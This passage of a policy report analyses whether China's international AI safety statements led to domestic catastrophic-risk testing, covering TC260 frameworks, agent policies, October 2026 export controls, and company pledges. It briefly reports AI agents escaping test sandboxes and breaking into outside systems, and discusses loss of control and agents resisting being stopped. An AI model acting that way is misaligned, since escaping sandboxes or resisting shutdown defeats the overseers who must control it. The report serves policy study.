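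China's diplomats have also used the frameworks. On 15 September 2026, foreign reporters asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun mentioned version 3.0 of the framework, released the day before, in his reply, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He could cite this policy document without needing companies' test results.

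### From frameworks to standards

In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to implement the first framework, and within about nine months it had finished some on labelling AI-generated content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that plans for technical standards included frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models.

The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, kept the focus on current harms from the 2024 drafts, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. TC260 had named weapons knowledge and loss of control in its advisory framework, but neither is among the content standard's 31 risks. A company could therefore meet the standard without addressing the framework's most serious risks. Timing may partly explain the omission, since drafting began before the committee could have learned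 much from its framework. The committee may also have decided that a content standard was the wrong place for tests for these risks.

TC260 gave AI its own working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Another group had previously covered AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, and that the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre and institutes that work on public security and technology evaluation. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results, which point 12 of the Action Plan also encourages. Zhou may have taken the idea of mutual recognition from the Action Plan, but he had reason to want it regardless of the Plan, because his laboratory evaluates models and would benefit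 if foreigners accepted its results.

In April TC260 named six priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature organisations' AI security is
- human-like chatbots
- AI agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

The list doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, though work on grading or guardrails could cover them. The grading standard continues the approach followed from the Initiative through version 2.0, but the priority is to grade applications rather than the general models behind them.

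Work on agents has come closest to addressing loss of control. TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, including one on security testing and evaluation. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) finds that the report focuses mainly on near-term problems, such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission, although some of its proposed limits on agents' autonomy suggest concern about loss of human control. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. If that standard includes a test of whether people can stop an agent, that could be China's first binding test for something close to loss of control.

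The immediate reason for this work was the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent program, in China in early 2026. The industry ministry, the cyber emergency centre and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings about it within weeks of each other, and Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up standards that were already in preparation. The episode explains the timing better than the 2023 Initiative or the 2025 Action Plan does. Concordia AI has a stake in the process because it has joined WG9, but the agencies' warnings are public.

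### CnAISDA's purpose at home and abroad

Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to the Bletchley summit and the British and American institutes that followed. Chinese experts with foreign contacts then wanted a body that could talk to those institutes. The network brings together Tsinghua University, government-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry. One of its leading figures is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

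CnAISDA's founders built it partly to meet a diplomatic need, and it gave China a body concerned with catastrophic risks. At home, it advises the government but cannot require companies to run tests. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that its foreign contacts had not yet led to substantive domestic safety policy. They attributed the government's support for CnAISDA largely to a wish to take part in global discussions.

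CnAISDA may have had more influence through its members. Singer and colleagues expected it to strengthen the standing of its member institutes and experts, and two of those institutes, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, now provide the chair and a vice-chair of WG9. CnAISDA, a network China set up to speak to foreigners, may thus have helped people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities get positions writing domestic standards. But both institutes were prominent in AI testing before CnAISDA existed, so TC260 might well have chosen the same people without it.

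According to ASPI, the CAC issued its own "Global Cooperation Initiative" on trustworthy agents at WAIC in July 2026, proposing a security framework for their whole life cycle, and the industry ministry and the economic planning ministry also released international plans. Geopolitechs had expected a clearer separation when version 2.0 came out in 2025, with the CAC keeping to its domestic rules and leaving diplomacy to the planned World AI Cooperation Organization. An official who drafts domestic rules on agents may now also have to defend China's position on them abroad. This overlap makes it easier for international promises to affect regulation, but also for officials to promise abroad only what they already intend to do at home.

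### Laws, policies and warnings in 2025 and 2026

China added a clause on AI to its revised Cybersecurity Law in late 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the clause signalled continued attention to AI safety but created no new legal requirements. Around the same time, a standards body released guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which the Action Plan had urged countries to prepare for. The guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly.

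A comprehensive AI law could go further. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have outlined a model law under which developers would have to assess and monitor risks that could cause a catastrophe through loss of control. This would come close to a legal duty to run catastrophic-risk tests, but it is only a proposal. Two state media articles in April 2026 argued against a systematic AI law for now, on the grounds that it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In August, a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation.

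Some of the 2026 measures apply to developers. In April, the industry ministry and nine other institutions completed rules that require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. A committee could ask for a test of whether a model can help with weapons, but whether it must do so will depend on supporting standards that CAICT and another institute plan to write.

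In May the CAC and two ministries issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the policy requires developers to improve their ability to notice, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Developers would probably need some tests to show this ability. But operational loss of control could include an agent deleting the wrong files, so those tests might have little to do with catastrophic risks.

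CAC officials issued sharper warnings in September. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass safety limits and sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems outside. Concordia AI headlined its 10 September brief with the regulator's warnings about loss of control and risks at the intersection of AI and biology. These warnings come closer to catastrophic-risk testing than anything in the Initiative, but they impose no obligations on companies.

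Recent events probably prompted Wang's warning. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Xi had also called for measures against loss of control in a July speech, so officials had his approval to raise the subject, but the details of Wang's warning match the incidents much more closely than the speech.

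### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that MOFCOM's announcement also requires companies, with immediate effect, to register exports of these technologies beforehand until the new list takes effect. This includes exports already under way. No earlier revision of the list had come with such a requirement.

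The draft would ban exports of AI with powerful cyberattack capabilities. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, summarises the criteria as high success rates in producing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replicating. The American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), adds that the ban applies to technology that meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Other advanced models would need an export licence. According to Colville, this applies to any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or is in the top ten of a performance or usage ranking.

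The cyberattack criteria matter for testing because they set levels of dangerous ability, which none of the international statements does. Unlike a parameter count, the rate at which a model escapes from a sandbox can only be measured by testing. If the ministries adopt and enforce the criteria, exporters will therefore need to test for cyberattack ability and some aspects of loss of control, even if the rule doesn't mention testing. But an exporter could lose foreign customers if its model scores high, so companies might choose tests that are unlikely to reveal dangerous abilities unless the ministries specify the tests or require an outside institute to run them.

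The rules would leave large gaps in protection against catastrophe. They would limit exports but let companies release the same model inside China. The Straits Times reported that they would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain and that other open-source exports could get automatic licences. The AI bans also do not cover help with biological or chemical weapons. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce a graded system for open-weight models, which could close the open-source gap if the grades depended on what a model can do.

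A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the controls were meant to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and promote its international governance. These aims repeat the themes of the Initiative and Xi's speech, but China also had commercial and strategic reasons for the controls. Chinese companies had become strong competitors in the affected industries, and according to ChinaTalk, the export list has become a collection of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The ministries might have proposed much the same controls without any diplomatic statement on AI safety.

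By 20 November, five days after the comment deadline, Akin reported that the registration duty was in force but the scope of both the controls and registration was still unsettled.

### What each measure requires

The table brings the measures together. "None reported" means that the accounts of a measure describe no such reference.

| Measure | Cites an international statement? | Names catastrophic risks? | Requires a test for them? | Binds companies? |
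|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC official's guidance to TC260, November 2023 | Yes, the Initiative | None reported | No | No |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Yes, according to later official texts | Yes, weapons knowledge and loss of control | No | No |
| CnAISDA, February 2025 | None reported | Yes, its main concern | No | No |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Yes, as the reason for version 1.0 | Yes, in more detail | No, but recommends an assessment system | No |
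| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, late 2025 | None reported | None reported | No | The law does, but the clause adds no duty |
| WG9, March 2026 | None reported | Its chair mentioned frontier risks | Not so far | No, but it can draft standards |
| Ethics review rules, April 2026 | None reported | None reported | Requires project reviews, not model tests | Yes |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | None reported | Partly, "operational loss of control" | None reported | Press accounts describe requirements |
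| CAC warnings, September 2026 | None reported | Yes, loss of control and AI-aided biology | No | No |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Not in its preface | Yes, loss of control | Recommendations only | No |
| Export controls, October 2026 | None reported, but the stated aims are similar | Partly, cyberattack, sandbox escape and self-replication | Not expressly, but the draft ban implies one | Registration does; bans and licences are still drafts |

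No measure both cites an international statement and binds companies. TC260's first two frameworks have the clearest connection to the Initiative, and both are voluntary. The export controls come closest to a binding test for dangerous abilities, but their only connection to the diplomacy is a few familiar phrases from a spokesperson.

### What Fudan University counts as follow-up

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) gives a similar picture from an institution close to the policy. Yao and a team at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reviewed developments since the Action Plan for a forum at WAIC. They describe a move from principles to working mechanisms, training and projects. Their summary of what China has done around the Action Plan covers work with multilateral bodies, open-source models, capacity building, digital infrastructure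 and industrial uses of AI. This emphasis fits the Action Plan, which devotes one of its 13 points to safety.

The review lists Framework 2.0 among China's domestic steps. It says the framework builds on practical experience and new technology, and does not credit the Action Plan. It also describes a global trend for safety governance to focus on the most advanced models, through capability evaluations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and thresholds. Experts at WAIC had urged this approach in 2025, so Chinese regulators might have followed the trend without an Action Plan.

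The Fudan team also suggests that domestic policy can shape diplomacy. It argues that both China and the United States want to establish evaluation frameworks and risk classifications at home, then persuade other countries to adopt them. On that view, Chinese diplomats would promote whatever tests the domestic system had already produced. A later standard could then resemble the Action Plan because both came from the same domestic plans, even though the Action Plan was published first.

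### Formality or cause

Officials who cite a leader's initiative may only be observing a formality. In China, they can easily present a document as implementing something that Xi announced, and doing so may protect them from criticism. If officials do this routinely, a citation is poor evidence of influence. For example, if they cited the Initiative in 90% of the documents that it caused and in 70% of similar documents that it did not cause, finding a citation would raise the probability of influence from 50% to only about 56%.

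The notices about TC260's frameworks show how loosely officials use such citations. The CAC's 2025 notice cited the Initiative as the reason for version 1.0, and new opportunities and challenges as the reason for version 2.0. A year later, the notice on version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), described both earlier versions, not just 1.0, as implementing the Initiative, and cited new trends and challenges as the reason for version 3.0. The preface to version 3.0 doesn't mention the Initiative, although that version treats loss of control more seriously than its predecessors. This suggests that the drafters no longer needed the Initiative to justify writing about loss of control.

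But version 3.0's preface doesn't cite the Initiative, so the citation can't be compulsory, which makes its use in version 1.0 slightly stronger evidence of influence. Gao's remarks are better evidence. He recommended the Initiative as a guide for standards ten months before the first framework appeared, so officials did not invent the connection afterwards. On this evidence, the Initiative probably encouraged TC260 to produce the framework, or to produce it sooner.

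TC260's drafting records could largely settle whether the Initiative influenced the framework. If work on the framework began before October 2023, the Initiative can at most have changed its contents or timing. If work began after Gao's remarks and the minutes include his suggestion, the case for influence would be strong. Successive drafts would also help, especially if the passages on human control or risk grading were added only after someone pointed to the Initiative. The finished text is less useful because many governments grade AI by risk, as the European Union does in its AI Act.

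A dispute over a testing requirement would be even better evidence of the Initiative's influence. If companies had objected to the requirement as too expensive, and officials had kept it because China had promised such a system abroad, the citation would have changed the outcome. So far, the risk-grading standard is the best place to look for such a dispute, because it is the most clearly traceable to the Initiative and companies will care how it grades their models. The Initiative could reasonably be given some of the credit if the finished standard puts models with dangerous biological knowledge in a high grade and requires tests to find them. If the standard instead grades systems mainly by their uses and number of users, TC260 will have carried out the Initiative's wording without adding any catastrophic-risk tests.

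## What Chinese companies pledged

At the end of 2024, no Chinese rule required developers to test for weapons risks or loss of control, but most of the leading developers had publicly promised to test their models. Concordia AI reported that on 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body that works closely with CAICT. Because such promises are easy to make, they are better evidence of what companies thought they had to promise publicly than of what they do, and what they leave out is equally informative.

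### The AIIA commitments

China AI Industry Alliance (2024) lists the first signatories under their registered names, which makes some of them hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears in the English translation as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology, and ByteDance only through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also signed, as did Huawei, the start-up 01.AI and two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and, through an AI subsidiary, China Telecom. Of the eight main developers, only Moonshot AI is missing, possibly because the alliance did not ask it to sign.

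Companies had good reason to sign because of who organised the pledge. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the industry ministry guides AIIA and oversees CAICT. He adds that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and an industry "self-discipline" pledge that became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could please the ministry and hope to influence any rules that followed.

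The signatories made six promises:

1. They will appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risks throughout a model's life and take suitable precautions when they release open-source models.
2. They will test models before each release or update, including by red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
3. They will protect training data against poisoning (tampering meant to corrupt the model) and keep users' data and business secrets private.
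4. They will secure the hardware and software that run their models, stage mock attacks on them and prepare for security incidents.
5. They will disclose how they govern safety, what their models can and cannot do, and what risks they may carry.
6. They will do research on the safety of frontier AI and share the findings.

None of the six promises mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks that a model might help someone carry out. The promise about infrastructure concerns attacks on the company's own systems. The closest the text comes to a catastrophic risk is the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which describes a possible problem with AI agents and robots. The phrase appears next to bias and discrimination in the promise about research, so a company could address it by publishing a paper without examining its own chatbot.

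The testing pledge focuses on ordinary commercial reliability. For large models, it prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could keep the pledge by checking whether its model gives sound medical and legal advice. Its red team could also ask the model about pathogens, but nothing in the wording prompts this.

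### The Seoul commitments compared

Seven months earlier, in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments had announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, which 16 companies initially accepted. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) doesn't name any weapon either, referring only to "severe risks" and "severe and novel threats". Unlike the Chinese pledge, though, it requires companies that accept it to decide for themselves which risks would be intolerable and to publish their answer.

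| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; red-team for severe threats, using outsiders as well as staff | Red-team before a release or update; focus on general abilities and five fields of use |
| Thresholds | Set levels at which severe risks become intolerable, explain them, give examples and monitor how close a model is | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
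| If safeguards are not enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Published framework | Publish one on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 | Disclose safety measures; no set document or date |
| Information about models | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable and unsuitable uses | Report capabilities, fields of use, limitations and potential risks |
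| Role of outsiders | Explain what part governments, academics and others play in assessing risks | Accept the oversight of "all stakeholders", without saying how |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | Longer promises on data and on infrastructure |

The AIIA's "baselines" differ from Seoul's "thresholds" because a company could set a baseline for anything, including the share of answers that contain forbidden political content, and the AIIA text attaches no consequence to crossing one. If a Seoul signatory found that its model gave serious help with a pathogen and could not fix the problem, releasing the model would break its commitment. The AIIA pledge would require only that the company have a process for identifying and reducing risks.

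Singer argues that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two contain similar promises and sometimes identical language. The order of the promises supports him. Before its numbered clauses, the Seoul text lists "current best practices", including red-teaming, cybersecurity, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks, and the use of AI to address the world's great challenges. The AIIA commitments cover all of these subjects in the same order. The Chinese drafters seem to have kept much of this introduction but left out the clauses on thresholds, which are the core of the Seoul agreement.

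The AIIA pledge has much less in common with China's own diplomatic texts. It contains no counterpart to the Initiative's main idea about testing, a system "based on AI risk levels". The pledge does not cite the Initiative, and neither Concordia AI nor Singer reports that the organisers cited it at the launch. The pledge's preamble shares the phrases "people-centered" and "AI for good" with the Initiative, but these are stock expressions in Chinese writing on AI.

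The Declaration of July 2024 is a somewhat more likely Chinese source for the pledge, because it recommends "self-discipline norms for the industry" and AIIA produced such norms five months later. It may have encouraged CAICT to act, or to act sooner. But AIIA had already organised a self-discipline pledge several years before the Declaration, so it did not need the Declaration to give it the idea. This evidence suggests that the pledge had a Chinese sponsor and followed a Chinese form, but took most of its content from foreign sources.

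Singer offers an explanation for why Chinese institutions would rewrite a foreign text instead of signing it. He thinks China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic project in the party's own language, because ideas last longer in Chinese policy if people can trace them to Chinese roots. He gives the Initiative as an example, since it appeared two weeks before China signed the Bletchley declaration. If he is right, the Initiative and the pledge resemble each other because both are Chinese versions of foreign projects, and the Initiative need not have led to the pledge.

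He also suggests that the drafters left out the thresholds because red lines could have looked too restrictive. After its crackdown on technology companies around the time of COVID, the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Open-weight releases may have been another reason. Developers cannot rely on filters to make a dangerous model safe once anyone can download it, so a promise not to deploy such a model would restrict open-weight developers more than others.

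### The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul

The creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer, but only Zhipu signed. In its press release, the UK government emphasised that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. MLex (2025) reported that Britain added them to the list on 7 February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. Joining committed the two Chinese companies to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened three days later.

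All three had also signed the AIIA commitments, so a Chinese company could accept thresholds and promise to withhold dangerous models without leaving the domestic scheme. But most AIIA signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, made only the weaker domestic promise. They may have disliked the thresholds, or preferred to make promises to an alliance under their own ministry rather than to two foreign governments.

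Unlike the AIIA text, the Seoul text also formally links a company's tests to its government's diplomacy. Companies' risk thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". China is the home government of Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, so a treaty it has joined, such as the convention banning biological weapons, should influence which risks the companies treat as intolerable. The Initiative would hardly count, because it is a unilateral statement and contains no thresholds to align with.

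These pledges have had little visible effect. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They added that compliance was patchy worldwide.

### CAICT asks for details

CAICT asked the companies that had signed the AIIA commitments to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It wanted to compile best practices for the industry. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risks, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the two American companies set levels of dangerous capability and describe what they will do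 if a model reaches them.

The request is the best evidence in the pledge's history that a state institution wanted to know about catastrophic-risk testing. CAICT pointed companies to methods designed for weapons risks and loss of control, although the text the companies had signed did not mention either type of weapon or a threshold. Its examples again came from abroad, not from the Initiative or the Declaration. CAICT asked for datasets and methods, so a company could answer fully without disclosing its model's scores.

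The public results appeared in July 2025, around the time of WAIC. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a website where CAICT and AIIA published brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic" and learned little from them about what individual companies do.

Concordia AI does not say how many of the practices concern weapons or loss of control, and it does not single out any that do. It follows these subjects closely, and in the same newsletter it highlighted a single remark about biological and chemical weapons at the conference. A disclosure that DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested whether its models would help with pathogens would have been more important news than that remark, so the summaries probably contained nothing so specific. The companies' original replies to CAICT may have contained more.

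The website also listed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecommunications equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin specialise in cybersecurity. None is a main developer of large language models. CAICT was evidently using the pledge to encourage good practice across the technology industry, and commitments broad enough to suit both phone makers and DeepSeek are unlikely to include demanding requirements on virology.

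### The new version presented at WAIC 2025

On 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, CnAISDA held a session at WAIC on AI development and safety. Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, presented the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework there with representatives of other research institutions. The framework repeats the first five AIIA commitments with minor wording changes, revises the sixth and adds a seventh on international cooperation.

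The revised sixth commitment gives misuse more attention. Signatories should now assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Those terms could include biological weapons, but, as Concordia AI points out, the Framework does not define the risks. The drafters also removed the passage on agents and robots, which included the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the only words in the old version that suggested loss of control.

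The pledge is vague, naming no catastrophic risks and setting no limits for them, although people who helped launch it knew how to do both. Yu warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai AI Lab, which helped present the Framework, published its own risk thresholds for several of these dangers during the conference. Those who helped launch the pledge may have thought that companies would not accept more, or that a general pledge was the wrong place for technical limits.

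The new seventh commitment connects the pledge with China's diplomacy. Signatories promise to join global discussions of AI safety, share their experience of assessing risks and help narrow the gap between countries in access to AI. The last two promises are also themes of the Action Plan. However, the two texts appeared on the same day, so the published Action Plan cannot have prompted the drafting of the commitment, though the same officials and scholars could have prepared both texts at the same time.

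A difference between the Chinese and English versions of the Framework also suggests that it was written with foreigners in mind. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as essential for winning the trust of society, while the English version refers to "the trust of the international community". The translator may have been careless, but the English version of the 2024 pledge had similar wording. CAICT said after the conference that foreign participants had highly praised China's work with leading companies on voluntary commitments.

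This fits the idea that officials need something from companies to present abroad. CAICT collected information from signatories in the spring, published a summary around the time of China's largest AI conference, and later reported foreign approval. But it presented only a pledge and a list of general practices. If foreign guests were as pleased as CAICT claimed, it had little reason to go back to the companies for test results.

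### Did DeepSeek stay out of a second round?

Singer, Elmgren and Guest described the Framework as a "second round of commitments" and wrote that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were conspicuously absent from it. If this were true, it would matter a great deal, because DeepSeek was by then China's best-known developer abroad. Dropping its promises after becoming famous would suggest that international attention had made it less willing to commit itself.

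A reader commented on the article that this was highly misleading. The commenter said the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not signed because it described later steps. The commenter added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were implementing the original commitments.

The Framework is a set of first-person promises, most of them copied from the 2024 pledge. It sets no tasks or dates, so it does not read like a work plan. The commenter may have had in mind CAICT's announcement about the Framework, in which CAICT said it would cooperate with the signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify results, so that companies put the Framework into practice.

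But the commenter appears to be right about DeepSeek. The preamble presents the Framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and research institutes. The published text lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence from it is not conspicuous. Concordia AI counted the five newcomers in addition to the original 17, so DeepSeek had not withdrawn from the first pledge. The website also grouped the 43 practices under six commitments, not seven, which suggests that companies were still reporting on the 2024 text.

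Most likely, research institutions issued a revised pledge that companies had not yet separately signed. A dated list of the companies that signed the seven-commitment version would show whether this is right. Until one is published, we can infer almost nothing from the episode about DeepSeek's attitude to safety.

### The pledges on AI agents in 2026

Chinese companies have continued to make such pledges. In July 2026, Tencent, Baidu, the delivery company Meituan and 28 others signed one on protecting personal information in AI agents, according to Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). It shows how readily companies sign pledges on matters that regulators already police, in this case privacy.

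A broader pledge followed on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary Douyin were among the 20 organisations that issued it. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) lists eight measures, several of which aim to make different companies' agents work together. The safety measure calls for risk assessment, monitoring, limits on behaviour and an automatic cut-off when an agent acts abnormally, to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control.

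The word for "out of control" is *shikong*, which Xi had used in his speech in July. The companies may have repeated it to win favour, but they had enough reason to use this ordinary Chinese word without his example. The CAC's policy of May 2026 had already named operational loss of control as a risk of agents, and the OpenClaw episode had made misbehaving agents a practical problem for these companies.

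The Wuzhen pledge still goes further than the AIIA commitments on loss of control. It includes the danger in a promise about how companies run their products, while the AIIA text put it under research. It also describes a safeguard that someone could test by making an agent misbehave and seeing whether the cut-off works. But the causes it mentions are technical faults and outside attacks, so companies could concentrate on everyday failures and never ask whether a model would try to resist being stopped. The pledge does not cover weapons, at least in Lianhe Zaobao's account.

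### What a signature can prove

Seven of the eight main developers joined the AIIA commitments at the start. All seven are unlikely to have been testing equally well, so a signature does little to distinguish the careful developers from the rest. The signatures are better evidence of CAICT's ability to persuade competitors to accept a common text, which it did within a year of the Seoul summit. A refusal to sign would be more informative, particularly if the company explained it, but Moonshot's absence from the list does not amount to a refusal.

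The strictness of a company's promises has not been a good guide to its behaviour either. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI accepted the Seoul thresholds but did not do what they had promised. DeepSeek made only the weaker AIIA promise, yet the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had run internal evaluations of such risks. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and DeepSeek had not announced any results. If the source was right, DeepSeek was running tests that its pledge did not require.

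A pledge also can't show when testing began. Companies could sign the AIIA commitments without changing their practices, whether they had red-teamed their models for years or had never done so. To show that the pledge made a difference, one would have to compare a company's tests before and after December 2024. The replies that CAICT collected in the spring of 2025 would help, because they should describe the datasets companies were using at the time. If those datasets contained questions about pathogens or attempts to escape oversight, the companies were testing for catastrophic risks, regardless of what the pledge omitted. CAICT could publish which risks the datasets covered without revealing the questions.

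The pledges gave critics a standard that Chinese companies had themselves accepted. The companies promised a Chinese industry body that they would red-team models before release, so they can't dismiss the practice as a foreign demand. They also promised to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation and service agreements. Anyone can check whether they do so by reading the papers they publish with each new model.

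## What Chinese developers published and how they released models

Companies' own publications are the most direct evidence of whether they test for catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broad attempt to grade the companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The index's summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, three of them Chinese: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

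### How the Index graded the Chinese companies

The institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts, one of them a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

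The domain called "risk assessment" comes closest to catastrophic-risk testing. It counts tests that companies have run on their current leading models, not tests they have promised, and has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- openness about the methods used to draw those capabilities out
- controlled trials of how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm
- independent review of the company's tests
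- testing by outsiders before release
- rewards for people who find and report flaws

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
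| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral failed on risk assessment. Every American-owned company passed, xAI only barely, and none got more than a C+. The overall grades were less divided by country, with Z.ai and Alibaba both finishing ahead of xAI.

Z.ai and Alibaba did better on "current harms", where they beat Meta as well as xAI. This domain covers performance on public benchmarks of model safety, along with privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use. Chinese rules may explain part of the result. A company that trains its model to refuse forbidden questions may well improve its results on both China's content-security tests and these benchmarks, although the two are not the same.

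None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document setting out which risks a developer watches for and what it will do about them. Z.ai was therefore still in breach of its Seoul commitment 16 months after the deadline. In its report, the institute criticised all three for leaving the subject to the government, a strategy for highly advanced AI that it called "complete passivity".

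A company could run tests and still get an F in risk assessment. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Three of the six indicators also depend on people outside the company, so a developer that tested thoroughly in private, or published results that nobody had reviewed, could still fail. The F grade also includes some scores above zero, such as xAI's overall score of 0.65 out of 4.3.

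This reliance on public evidence may put Chinese companies at a greater disadvantage than others. Filings with the CAC are not public, and only general summaries of companies' replies to CAICT about the AIIA commitments became public in July 2025. The institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to try to reduce this problem. Companies could also use the survey to report tests they had not published. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

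The Index is most useful as a baseline. Its evidence ends more than two and a half years after the Initiative, ten months after the Action Plan and six weeks before Xi's speech at WAIC. The companies had plenty of time to publish tests in response to the first three statements, but the reviewers still found too little to give any of them a pass. Grades also did not improve between the winter 2025 edition and this one. Alibaba stayed at D- overall, Z.ai slipped from D to D-, and DeepSeek fell from D to F. Small changes mean little because the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, but the grades give no sign that the Action Plan led companies to disclose more.

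The Index leaves out five of China's eight main developers: Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* draws more on Chinese-language material and can serve as a check on the Index. Its 2026 edition appeared on 14 July with a companion website.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

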